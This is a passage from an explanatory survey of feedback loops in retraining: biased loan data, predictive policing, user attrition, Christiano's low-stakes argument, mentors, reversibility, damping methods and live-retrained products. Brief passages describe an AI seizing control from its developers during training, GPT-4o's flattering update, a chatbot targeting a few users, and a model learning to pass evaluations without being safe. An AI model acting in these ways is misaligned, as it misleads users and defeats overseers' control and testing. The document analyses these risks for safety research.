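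In a similar example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the dangerous action is available in every round, so a learner that starts well can still enter the trap later. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms occasionally try a random action in case it is better. One that tries the dangerous action in 1% of rounds has a 63% chance of entering the trap within 100 rounds. Kosoy notes that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their guarantees usually assume that no traps exist or that the environment resets after each attempt, which is realistic for a video game but not for surgery.

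### Rejected applicants

Retraining can also get stuck in a state that a different policy could leave. For example, a lender sees repayments only on the loans it grants, so it may never get the data that would correct a mistaken rejection.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how wrong this can make a model. In a version of the paper's example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The bank forecasts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and 3, and lends if the forecast is at least 50%. If the bank could see every applicant's outcome, the best permitted model would be θ = 0, which lends to everyone.

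Suppose the bank starts at θ = 0.1 instead. It forecasts a 47.5% chance of repayment for the larger group, so it rejects them all. Its records now contain only the smaller group, who all repay, and retraining raises θ to 3. The bank then forecasts a 5% chance of repayment for the larger group, who would all have repaid. The applicants haven't changed, so this can happen even without self-induced shift in the population.

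*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common practice called reject inference, in which lenders fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from approved applicants. Reject inference would happen to give the right answer in this example, but the records would look the same if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, an algorithm that never observes a group's outcomes can't learn anything about that group without further assumptions.

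Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious assumption. The lender sets a range that it is confident contains the rejected applicants' repayment rate, then trains with a loss that accounts for the worst case within that range. They prove that one round of this training produces a model close to the one that training on all the outcomes would produce. The possible gap between the two models grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the range. In their lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining on all the outcomes.

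With a range of 0 to 100%, the method would lower θ to about 0.1 in the example. That is much closer to the right model than θ = 3, but the forecast for the larger group is still only 47%, and the bank still rejects them. To leave this state, the bank would have to lend to some applicants whom its model rejects and accept the risk of extra defaults.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

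Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers, who then record more incidents there. A 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that one such program, PredPol, would keep sending police to the same parts of Oakland, California. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a model based on an urn of coloured balls.

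Ensign and colleagues model policing as draws from an urn, where red balls stand for recorded crime in neighbourhood A and black balls for recorded crime in neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. In the model, officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

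If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and further patrols never correct it. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second neighbourhood approaches 100%, although its fair share is about 52%.

That result describes the very long run. With 100 balls of each colour at the start and one patrol a day, it would take roughly 8,000 years for the second neighbourhood to get two-thirds of the patrols. The process is much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of removal each day. Within 1,000 days nearly all patrols were going to the first neighbourhood, although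 its fair share based on those rates was 56.7%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If they count as much as incidents that officers discover, the formula for the urn without expiry gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents also report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues correct the remaining error by discarding some of the discovered incidents. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the police ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The urn then converges to the true ratio of crime rates, and in simulations PredPol's patrols fluctuated around that ratio. The researchers warn that the correction may fail if reporting or discovery rates differ between areas. The correction also requires some patrols in every area, because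 weighting cannot recover information about an area without records.

### Users who leave

Some non-native speakers stopped using voice assistants that understood them poorly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that such departures can make a fair model unfair, even when two groups start out equal.

In one of their examples, half the users want a setting of −1 and half want 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). Equal numbers of new users from both groups join every round. The best compromise is 0, where every user has a loss of 1 and 37% stay.

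Suppose chance makes the second group 1% larger than usual and the first 1% smaller. Retraining moves the setting to 0.01, which suits the second group slightly better, so more of them stay. The imbalance grows to about 1.1% in the next round. While it is small, it keeps growing by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, just as errors do in z = a + bθ when b is 1.10. Eventually the setting approaches 1, and almost everyone in the second group stays, compared with fewer than 2% of the first.

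As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the users with the highest losses. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they have to decide how small a group to protect. In a simulated classification task, the smaller group's accuracy usually fell sharply after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining, but stayed near 80% with the weighted version.

The researchers also asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets written in either African-American English or Standard-American English, using an autocomplete system, and then used their answers to simulate repeated retraining. The weighted version raised the share of the African-American English group who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. But the workers were assigned a dialect and only said whether they would stay, so the experiment did not observe anyone leaving.

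New users keep arriving in this model, so a neglected group never disappears completely. A bad reputation could stop new users from arriving. Belief lock-in could cause a similar loss of information without anyone leaving, if users' feedback began to repeat the AI system's errors.

### The low-stakes argument

Some researchers argue that continued retraining would be enough if no small number of decisions could do lasting damage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sets out this case in *low stakes alignment*. There, an aligned model is roughly one that acts as people would want. His argument can be put as follows:

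1. No single decision matters much.
2. Developers can judge the model's recent decisions accurately.
3. Training on those judgements keeps pace with changes in the situations the model meets.
4. Therefore, the model's average performance stays close to that of an aligned model.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value of the future if the system is aligned afterwards (here ρ does not mean feedback strength). Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before training on an earlier one takes effect. Christiano aims for a total shortfall of at most about ρk√T over T decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, this target allows an average shortfall per decision of about 0.1 over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million.

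Suppose an aligned system made every decision, and its decisions were then replaced one by one, in order, with those the real model made. Each replacement would lower the value of the future by some amount, and the total shortfall is the sum of these amounts. Each amount includes the decision's effects on everything that follows, so a small total means good performance, which low static regret does not guarantee.

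In the two-worlds problem, the first decision is worth T, so ρ is T and the bound is T√T, which is more than the total value at stake. Premise 1 excludes such cases but still allows gradual harm. Christiano imagines a world where every big change takes thousands of days, and writes that it could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand." Preventing that depends on premise 2.

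Self-induced shift makes premise 2 hard to satisfy. Accurate feedback would have to cover rejected applicants and account for users who approve of a change only because the model changed them. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of each decision, partly because some effects take years to appear. He studies the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, so he wants researchers to work on the difficulty of satisfying premise 2.

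Premise 3 relies on a regret guarantee for gradient descent that doesn't cover neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. He also expects a model to adapt eventually when its inputs change, if developers keep retraining it. Whether it adapts depends on how they retrain it, since exact retraining made the navigation forecasts swing ever more widely.

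David Krueger, who helped introduce the term auto-induced distributional shift, raises a problem for premise 1. If an AI seized control from its developers, that would itself be a distributional shift caused by the AI. It could happen during training, before the developers had decided to deploy anything. They could collect data on the new situation only after the seizure, when they might no longer control the training.

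One could reply that this is still ordinary distributional shift, from situations where the AI cannot escape to one where it can. But developers can't safely collect examples of real opportunities to escape, so the usual remedy of training on the new situation comes too late. Christiano rules such events out by assuming a low-stakes setting, in which the world's AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control. He treats catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem. This makes the argument consistent, but whether premise 1 is true then depends on what each new system can do, and a more capable successor could make it false while doing the same job.

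According to a later comment on the essay, existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, leaving abrupt, irreversible actions as the main concern. The GPT-4o update only partly fits this claim. OpenAI had a chance to correct the update, but retraining on the user feedback that had favoured it would have reinforced the model's flattery.

### Asking a mentor before acting

The two-worlds argument assumes that a learner can find out about an action only by trying it. If a mentor already knows which first action is safe, the learner can ask once, copy the answer and lose nothing. Work by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues turned this idea into guarantees for longer tasks, as did *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). In the table, H is roughly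 how many rounds ahead the agent plans, T is the number of rounds, and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation.

| Method | Guarantee | What the mentor must know | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Total regret grows as H^(3/4) | How to avoid every trap, and at least sometimes the best action | About H^(1/4) times |
| Cohen and Hutter | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and probably never causes a new kind of event by itself | How to avoid the harmful events | Less and less often, at no stated rate |
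| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Adds almost nothing to the mentor's own risk of catastrophe | Safe actions that follow a learnable rule | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Average reward approaches the mentor's, even with traps | Good actions that follow a learnable rule | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times |

Kosoy's agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and about its mentor. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still finds plausible, the mentor might take the same action. The mentor never enters traps, so the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Ignoring constants, the formulas give about 32 requests for help and an average regret of 3% for a horizon of a million rounds. But the constants grow steeply with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only a finite number of situations.

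Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers enough possible worlds to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan whose worst outcome across those worlds is best. For any event that has never happened, one possible world is exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event occurs. No observation can rule this world out until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing the event. If that world starts with 0.1% of the agent's belief, covering 99.999% of its beliefs keeps the risk of causing the event at or below 1%.

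This guarantee is relevant to Krueger's concern because an AI seizing control would be unprecedented, and developers don't have to describe the catastrophe in advance. The same caution applies to beneficial events that have never happened. The method also requires the true world to be among those the agent considers, and the calculations are impossible in practice except for very simple sets of worlds.

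Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that being able to ask a mentor for help doesn't always prevent catastrophe. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 kinds, and knowing the safe action in one kind doesn't help the agent find it in the others. The wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe, but an agent that asks about 1,000 kinds and guesses on the rest has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding it.

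Their positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough to learn, and that an action safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. The 2025 paper uses the same approach to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. If each situation is described by one measurement, a million rounds would require about 32,000 questions, ignoring constants. With ten measurements, the agent would ask in more than half of all rounds. The agent also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the researchers describe as a major open problem.

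Self-induced shift makes all these methods harder to apply, because the mentor's advice has to remain good in situations the agent itself created. A doctor who has supervised an AI surgeon for years, for example, may have little recent practice in the operations the AI now performs.

### Safe exploration and reversibility

Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two methods of safe exploration that need no mentor and guarantee that the learner will satisfy safety limits that are unknown at the start. Both require the learner to begin with a policy that is safe with some margin, to observe the safety costs of its actions, and to return regularly to a starting state. A robot in a laboratory may meet these conditions, but a recommender that has changed its users can't return them to their starting state.

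Another approach is to estimate, before acting, whether the agent can undo the action. A method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) learns this from the order of events. If broken glass appears after whole glass but never before it, breaking the glass is probably irreversible. The method has no formal regret guarantee. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method depends on the agent's own experience, so an agent that opens doors but never closes them could wrongly conclude that opening a door is irreversible. The paper's own method instead keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action is and combines it with a way to roll back mistakes.

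For AI agents that use software tools, *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those that can be undone exactly, such as renaming a file; those that may cost money to undo, such as making a booking with a cancellation fee; and those that can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has read. The paper argues that a better model can't make its past actions easier or less expensive to undo. Developers would have to change the tools, for example by adding a delay before emails go out, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

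*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an action is and writes out the recovery steps so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) found that most of the recovery methods it tested worked, but the one for an unfinished merge in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, did not, and restoring a page depended on the browser. It concludes that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way to restore it, and protection for any work done since. Even then, the command can't reverse effects outside the system.

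The same limit applies to withdrawing a model. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not reverse what users had already done on the advice of the newer one. A staged release would have exposed fewer people to that advice before the company could respond.

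## Methods that damp the loop

Restoring an earlier model can't undo what people did on the advice of a bad one, so developers have reason to keep retraining from oscillating or diverging. They can move only part of the way to each new fit, penalize extreme models, reuse older data, estimate how people will respond before releasing a model, or change how often they release one. Which of these works depends largely on the sign of b in z = a + bθ, because a negative b makes the loop overshoot and a positive b makes it reinforce itself.

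### Smaller steps

Exact retraining moves the model all the way to the new fit. Developers can instead move it a fraction η (eta) of the way, so that

next θ = θ + η(a + bθ − θ).

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 − b). With a = 1 and b = −1.2, a full step (η = 1) gives a factor of −1.2, so the swings grow. A half step gives 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.1, so each round removes 90% of the distance. Any step below about 0.91 converges, and developers who knew b could reach the stable point in one round with a step of about 0.45.

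Smaller steps don't stop a runaway loop. With b = 1.2, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive step size η. The stable point is −5, but from θ = 0 the new fit is 1, so any step towards the fit moves θ away from the stable point. A half step only slows the growth from 20% to 10% a round. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that once the feedback strength ρ reaches 1, gradient descent can fail whatever positive step sizes the developers choose. If the loss isn't strongly convex, gradient descent can fail at any feedback strength.

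Small steps also slow a loop that would converge steadily without them. With b = 0.95, cutting the distance to the stable point a thousandfold takes 135 rounds with full steps and 273 with half steps. Small steps also increase the lag when external drift moves the stable point. If b is 0.5 and the stable point rises by 0.1 each round, the lasting lag is 0.2 with full steps and 0.4 with half steps.

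### Penalties and the stable signal

Developers often add a penalty on large parameters or predictions, a practice called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. A penalty can also damp feedback. If training minimizes ½(z − θ)² + ½wθ², where w is the strength of the penalty, the next model is

(a + bθ)/(1 + w).

With a = 1, b = 1.2 and w = 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so retraining converges to a prediction of 3.33. Without the penalty, the stable point is −5. Deploying 3.33 produces an outcome of 5, so the prediction is a third too low. Raising the prediction to 5 would raise the outcome to 7, so the prediction would still be too low.

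The penalized model can still be useful for ranking. Suppose a platform predicts watch times for two videos, both with b = 1.2. The weaker video has a = 1 and the stronger has a = 4, but the first model badly overrates the weaker one.

| Round | Weaker video, no penalty | Stronger video, no penalty | Weaker video, w = 0.5 | Stronger video, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 57.2 | 29.8 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
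| 10 | 149.8 | 103.8 | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 3.3 | 13.3 |

Without a penalty, the first model's mistake lasts forever and the gap keeps widening. With the penalty, the order is correct after five rounds, and the predictions end up in a ratio of 1 to 4, the same ratio as the values of a.

Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, from July 2026, proves this for any number of items. The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which for a video might be its quality. If b is positive and w is larger than b − 1, penalized retraining converges to predictions proportional to the stable signal, however strong the feedback. It recovers the signal's direction, meaning the proportions between predictions, but not their size. Without the penalty, the stable points for the two videos would be −5 and −20, which rank the stronger video last.

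A platform that only needs a ranking can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that this also recovers the right direction under any positive feedback, as long as the first model isn't exactly the reverse of the signal. Convergence slows as feedback gets stronger. If outcomes are 90% the model's influence and 10% quality, a model that starts unrelated to quality comes within 10 degrees of the right direction in at most 24 rounds.

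Anagnostides and colleagues object that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 can be destructive, because it may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In an invented example, viewers watch a drama series for 1 minute at any prediction up to 2, because the platform hides it. Between 2 and 5, each extra unit of prediction adds 3 minutes, and above 5 they watch for 10 minutes. Without a penalty, retraining can settle at 1 or at 10, depending on where it starts. Bringing ρ below 1 takes a penalty above 2, although any penalty above 1 leaves only one equilibrium. With w = 2.5, retraining ends at 0.29 from every starting point, so the platform hides a series that people would have watched for 10 minutes. A penalty of 0.5 would have kept an equilibrium at 6.67, where people still watch for 10 minutes, but retraining might not have reached it.

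The two positions rest on different assumptions. Hardt's main result requires outcomes to change linearly with predictions or, for yes-or-no outcomes, linearly in the log-odds. A straight-line response has at most one stable point (unless b is exactly 1), so a penalty has no extra stable points to remove. Anagnostides and colleagues allow any response whose steepness has a limit, including the curved one for the drama series.

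Hardt's ranking result also requires every item to have the same b. If the stronger video had b = 0.2 and the weaker one kept b = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 would give them predictions of 3.08 and 3.33, so the weaker video would rank first. This could easily happen on a real platform, since promotion probably helps some videos much more than others. Developers therefore need to know whether feedback differs between items before they rely on a penalized ranking.

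### Adjusting the penalty as a robot learns

Developers seldom know how large a penalty they need. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that adjusts the penalty during imitation learning, where a robot trains on an expert's corrections. The algorithm divides the distance the best-fitting policy moved between rounds by the distance the deployed policy moved. If the ratio is above 1, the best-fitting policy moved further, so the algorithm raises the penalty slightly. It can lower the penalty when the ratio is below 1. With one setting used in the paper, an average ratio of 2 raises the penalty by 10%.

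The researchers tested this on simulated robots, in conditions chosen so that the standard algorithms would not converge. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole by pushing left or right with a fixed force. The robot learned to do about as well as its expert when the pushes were weak, but when they were five times as strong, the performance of DAgger, which trains on all corrections so far, jumped up and down from one round to the next. The adaptive penalty reduced these jumps in most of ten trials with different starting angles. A simulated two-legged walker, which hadn't learned stably without the penalty, settled after about 200 rounds with it.

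On a one-legged hopper, the same method made learning steadier, but the robot travelled a shorter distance on average. Lee and colleagues warn that too large a penalty dominates the task, so the policy converges to whatever minimizes the penalty. They advise developers to track the result they want, such as distance travelled, as well as the training loss.

### Reusing older data

Training on the last two batches of data together also damps overshooting. In the recurring model, the next prediction is then the average of the last two outcomes. This has the same effect as when half the drivers reacted to the navigation service's previous forecast. With b = −1.2, the swings shrink by about 23% a round, and the method converges for any b between −2 and 1.

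Training on all the data so far is equivalent to taking smaller and smaller steps, because after t rounds the newest batch moves the prediction only 1/t of the way toward the value that batch alone would give. The predictions converge for any b below 1, however negative, though very slowly when b is close to 1. They still diverge when b is above 1.

Khorsandi and colleagues studied which mixtures of old datasets work best. For losses that are strongly convex in the prediction, they had shown that retraining on the latest data converges when their measure of feedback strength is below 1. They proved that averaging the last two datasets raises this limit to about 1.155, provided deployment doesn't make any kind of case much rarer. Averaging more datasets gave no better guarantee.

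The higher limit looks reliable for loops that overshoot, but not for self-reinforcing ones. When the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is near 50%, the researchers' measure is close to the size of b. At b = 1.1, averaging two datasets only slows the growth from 10% to about 7% a round, until the predictions reach the edge of their permitted range.

The researchers simulated lending with credit records and had rejected applicants change some of their features. They trained models on different amounts of old data and measured how much each model's loss changed once people responded to it. Using two datasets instead of one cut that change nearly in half in the early rounds, and some of the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Adding more datasets helped further, but by less each time, and memory use and training time grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

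Mixing old datasets can speed up convergence only up to a limit. Under the assumptions of the original convergence theorem, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a case where each round leaves at least about ρ/2 of the previous distance to the stable point, whichever old datasets the developers combine. Adding a penalty on the distance from the current model doesn't improve on this limit. The penalty has the same effect as a smaller step in the recurring model, so it doesn't move the stable point.

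Old data also go out of date, and for language models, old generated text preserves earlier mistakes.

### Anticipating the response

Developers who can estimate how people respond can find the stable point without waiting for the loop to settle. In the recurring model, two deployments are enough. If developers also know how the spread of outcomes changes, they can calculate the optimal point. In the betting example, where retraining shrank the stake to zero, a gambler who knew that z = 0.75θ would have staked the maximum.

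More parameters require more deployments. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows how to recover the full response when each retraining moves the model in a new direction. A model with 100 parameters then needs at least 101 deployments, which would take nearly three years at 36 a year. Developers can save time by testing many variants at once on randomly chosen groups of users, as long as the groups don't affect each other.

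Suppose watch times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and a platform deploys two predictions that are 2 seconds apart. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 20,000 viewers in each group, and a standard error of 0.01 takes 500,000. The test barely raises the loss, since both predictions are close to the best one. In medicine, a deliberately altered forecast could change a patient's treatment, so the same experiment could be unacceptable.

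When b is near 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the calculated stable point. If a is 1 and b is 0.95, the stable point is 20. An estimate of 0.93 for b would put it at 14.3, and an estimate of 0.97 would put it at 33.3. If the response is curved, a line drawn through two deployments may also be far off anywhere else.

Developers can reduce the number of experiments by assuming more about how the data respond to a deployment. Farina and Perdomo note that all known algorithms for finding optimal points make strong simplifying assumptions. Miller and colleagues assume that a deployment can only shift or stretch the data in a regular way. Another approach assumes that predictions change outcomes but not people's features, so it doesn't cover cases like loan applicants who adjust their card use.

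### Greedy and lazy deployment

Updating a model's parameters doesn't change anyone's behaviour until developers deploy the result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two deployment schedules. Greedy deployment updates the model after every record and releases it immediately. Lazy deployment collects a larger batch while the current model stays in use, makes many small updates on that batch, and then releases the result.

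Both schedules converge when ρ is below 1. Under greedy deployment, the average squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k releases. Feedback slows this down by reducing the effective curvature of the loss from γ to γ − εβ, which is close to zero when ρ is close to 1. Lazy deployment can converge much faster per release if each batch is larger than the last. Ignoring constants, the greedy schedule needs 10,000 records and 10,000 releases to reach a squared distance of 0.0001. The lazy schedule needs about a million records but only 100 releases if its batches grow with the square of the release number.

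The researchers tested both schedules on the recurring model with a = 10 and random noise. The greedy schedule did better when b was small, and the lazy one did better when b was close to 1. The same pattern appeared in the simulation of loan applicants who alter their features. At a sensitivity of 0.001, the greedy schedule did better. At a sensitivity of 100, far outside the range where either method has a guarantee, the lazy schedule did much better, especially with fast-growing batches.

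These tests used positive values of b, and the result reverses if the loop overshoots strongly. With b = −1.2, a lazy schedule that trains until it reaches each new fit swings more and more widely, as exact retraining does, while the greedy schedule takes small steps and settles. Developers therefore need to know the direction of the feedback as well as its strength. A navigation service, for example, would do better to update its forecasts gradually than to save up a month of data and replace the old model.

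### Finding a stable mixture in few deployments

Farina and Perdomo argue that releasing a model often costs more than collecting data, so developers should try to keep releases to a minimum. Their September 2026 method narrows the search after each release, somewhat like a guessing game in which every answer is "higher" or "lower".

In the one-parameter tutoring example, all students drop out if the prediction is 0.5 or lower, and all graduate if it is higher. The method first deploys 0.5. Everyone drops out, so the data support a higher prediction, and the method discards everything below 0.5. It then deploys 0.75, everyone graduates, and it discards everything above 0.75. It continues with 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, halving the remaining range each time.

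After seven deployments, the range has narrowed to between 0.5 and 0.508. Both ends are poor forecasts, since the outcome is 1 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. But if the school picks one at random each year, with equal odds, switching to any fixed prediction would reduce the squared error on the resulting data by at most 0.004. The school that trained on all its past data needed 100 years to bring this gap within 0.025.

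When there are d parameters, each deployment shows the direction in which the average loss increases, and the method discards the part of the range that lies in that direction. When little of the range remains, it calculates the mixture's probabilities from the data it already has. The number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/tolerance), so tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 about doubles it. A no-regret algorithm whose regret grows as √T would need 10,000 times as many rounds for the same improvement. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case when the tolerance is below 1/d.

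The number of deployments needed also grows with the number of parameters. A scoring rule with 20 weights might be feasible, but a model with 1,000 weights would need thousands of deployments, and language models have billions of parameters. The method also requires a convex loss. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo prove that every mixture of models, whatever odds the developers choose, leaves a gap of at least ¼ between its loss and the best single model's. The population must also respond the same way throughout the search, so the method can't handle external drift or users who remember earlier models.

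Some of the models the method deploys could be harmful, because it chooses them to narrow the search rather than to serve users well. For example, the school's search begins with a prediction of 0.5, which causes every student to drop out.

### Held-back users and staged release

Developers can keep some users on a fixed older model and include their data in training. These users' records weaken the feedback, as does text that no model has influenced. Suppose a is 1, b is 1.2, and a quarter of users stay on a model that predicts 0. Retraining then has an effective b of 0.9 and settles on a prediction of 10. But this prediction is wrong for both groups, because the outcome is 13 for users of the new model and 1 for the rest.

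The held-back group may be more valuable as a comparison group for measuring b. If developers keep these users' data out of training, they can still measure b without distorting the model. However, the held-back users go without improvements, and developers can miss slow effects if they change the group's members too often.

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This limits how many people a faulty version can harm, and it can also damp overshooting. If half of users always have the newest version and half have the previous one, the data match a mixture of the last two datasets, and the swings at b = −1.2 die out.

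Small rollout stages can hide effects that depend on how many people use a model. If 1% of drivers follow a new forecast, an extra minute of predicted delay shortens the real delay by only about 0.012 minutes. If all drivers follow it, the same extra minute shortens the real delay by 1.2 minutes. Developers of navigation, pricing or trading systems learn little about feedback from the first 1% of users.

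### Products retrained on live use

Some companies now retrain models on live use several times a day. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that the company releases new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accept or reject. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* gives a turnaround of 1.5 to 2 hours.

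Cursor trained its model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is high enough, because unhelpful suggestions interrupt people's work. For example, if an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and making no suggestion scores 0, then a suggestion has a positive expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates Cursor's announcement to that month.

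Those two figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. The new model therefore mainly reduces interruptions, which was the aim.

The acceptance rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from changes in users. People who see fewer bad suggestions may check the remaining ones less carefully. The log also doesn't record whether users would have accepted a suggestion the model withheld, so the mistake of wrongly withholding a suggestion is hard to correct. Cursor could learn about both problems by keeping some users on an old version and occasionally showing suggestions that the model would have withheld.

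Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, its agent model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals and updates the model's parameters. Cursor says the whole process takes about five hours, so it can release several versions a day. It acknowledges that an update may make the model worse in unexpected ways, and runs each version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, before release.

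This schedule keeps the training data close to what the current model produces. But people's habits change over weeks, and a five-hour cycle measures only their immediate reactions. If programmers gradually come to rely on the model and write less themselves, the change will be spread over a hundred or more versions, so no single comparison between versions is likely to reveal it.

### Fast updates and time to test

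Frequent retraining leaves little time to test each version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluations depend on developers freezing a model, so that people use the same version that evaluators tested. If a model keeps learning after the test, its refusals can weaken or it can acquire dangerous knowledge, and the evaluation no longer describes the model in use. Cursor still freezes and tests each version, but it has only hours to do so, while careful outside testing can take weeks. If a new version came out every five hours, about 100 would be released during a three-week audit.

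Slower updates also make a system less safe. In Christiano's low-stakes argument, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the number of decisions a system makes before training can correct it. Waiting three weeks instead of five hours makes that number about 100 times as large. In the earlier fraud example, the detector's catch rate fell from 95% to 12% after three weeks without an update.

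Continual training and careful tests catch different mistakes. Continual training corrects common errors that leave evidence in the data, such as a new type of fraud that victims report. It does little about a rare action that causes great harm the first time, or about a model that behaves well in the situations it trains on and badly in new ones. Developers can test for such behaviour before release, but tests are less useful against attackers who change their methods every week.

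One compromise is to release only versions that have passed an audit, even if they are a few weeks old, while training continues in the background. This works for a general assistant if users' needs change slowly, but a fraud detector would lose most of the benefit of retraining. Developers could instead update a narrow fraud or spam filter every day and the general model only after longer tests. The Oxford essay proposes separating the parts of a model that encode safety behaviour from the parts that learn during use, but current training methods store both kinds of behaviour in the same parameters.

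The essay also proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from the tested version. That distance has to be measured from the last version that passed a full test. If developers compare each version only with the one before and accept a 0.5% drop in a safety score each time, 120 such drops would lower the score by 45%. Comparing answers to a fixed set of questions is more informative than measuring the distance between parameters, but it could miss a change that affects few users, such as the chatbot learning to target 2% of its users.

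Constant testing creates a further risk, because the Oxford essay warns that if a model learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data, but the model could still learn elsewhere what a test looks like. The essay suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal survive each update, although it said in January 2026 that mature tools for this did not yet exist.

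It also recommends logging what a model learned from deployment, so that investigators can trace a harmful change afterwards, and giving regulators continuous access rather than relying on a single approval. Logs would also help developers, because without a record of which version each user saw and when, they cannot separate the effect of a model from external drift or tell which of the methods below they need.

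### The methods compared

| Method | What it damps | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Overshooting | Slower convergence and a longer lag behind drift | b is 1 or more |
| Penalty on large predictions | Overshooting and runaway growth | Predictions that are too small | Feedback differs between items, or the penalty removes a useful stable point |
| Adaptive penalty | Swings between successive policies | An estimate of the target's movement in each round | The penalty outweighs the task |
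| Reusing older data | Overshooting and random error | Memory, training time and outdated records | b is above 1, or drift is fast |
| Estimating the response | Any loop with a simple, steady response | At least one more deployment than there are parameters, for a straight-line response | b is near 1, the response is curved, or it changes |
| Greedy deployment | Overshooting | Constant releases, with little time to test | Feedback is strong and positive |
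| Lazy deployment | Random error, with few releases | More records, and longer use of each old model | b is below −1 |
| Narrowing the search | Feedback of any strength, including cutoffs | Exploratory models and random choices between models | The loss is not convex, there are many parameters, or the response changes |
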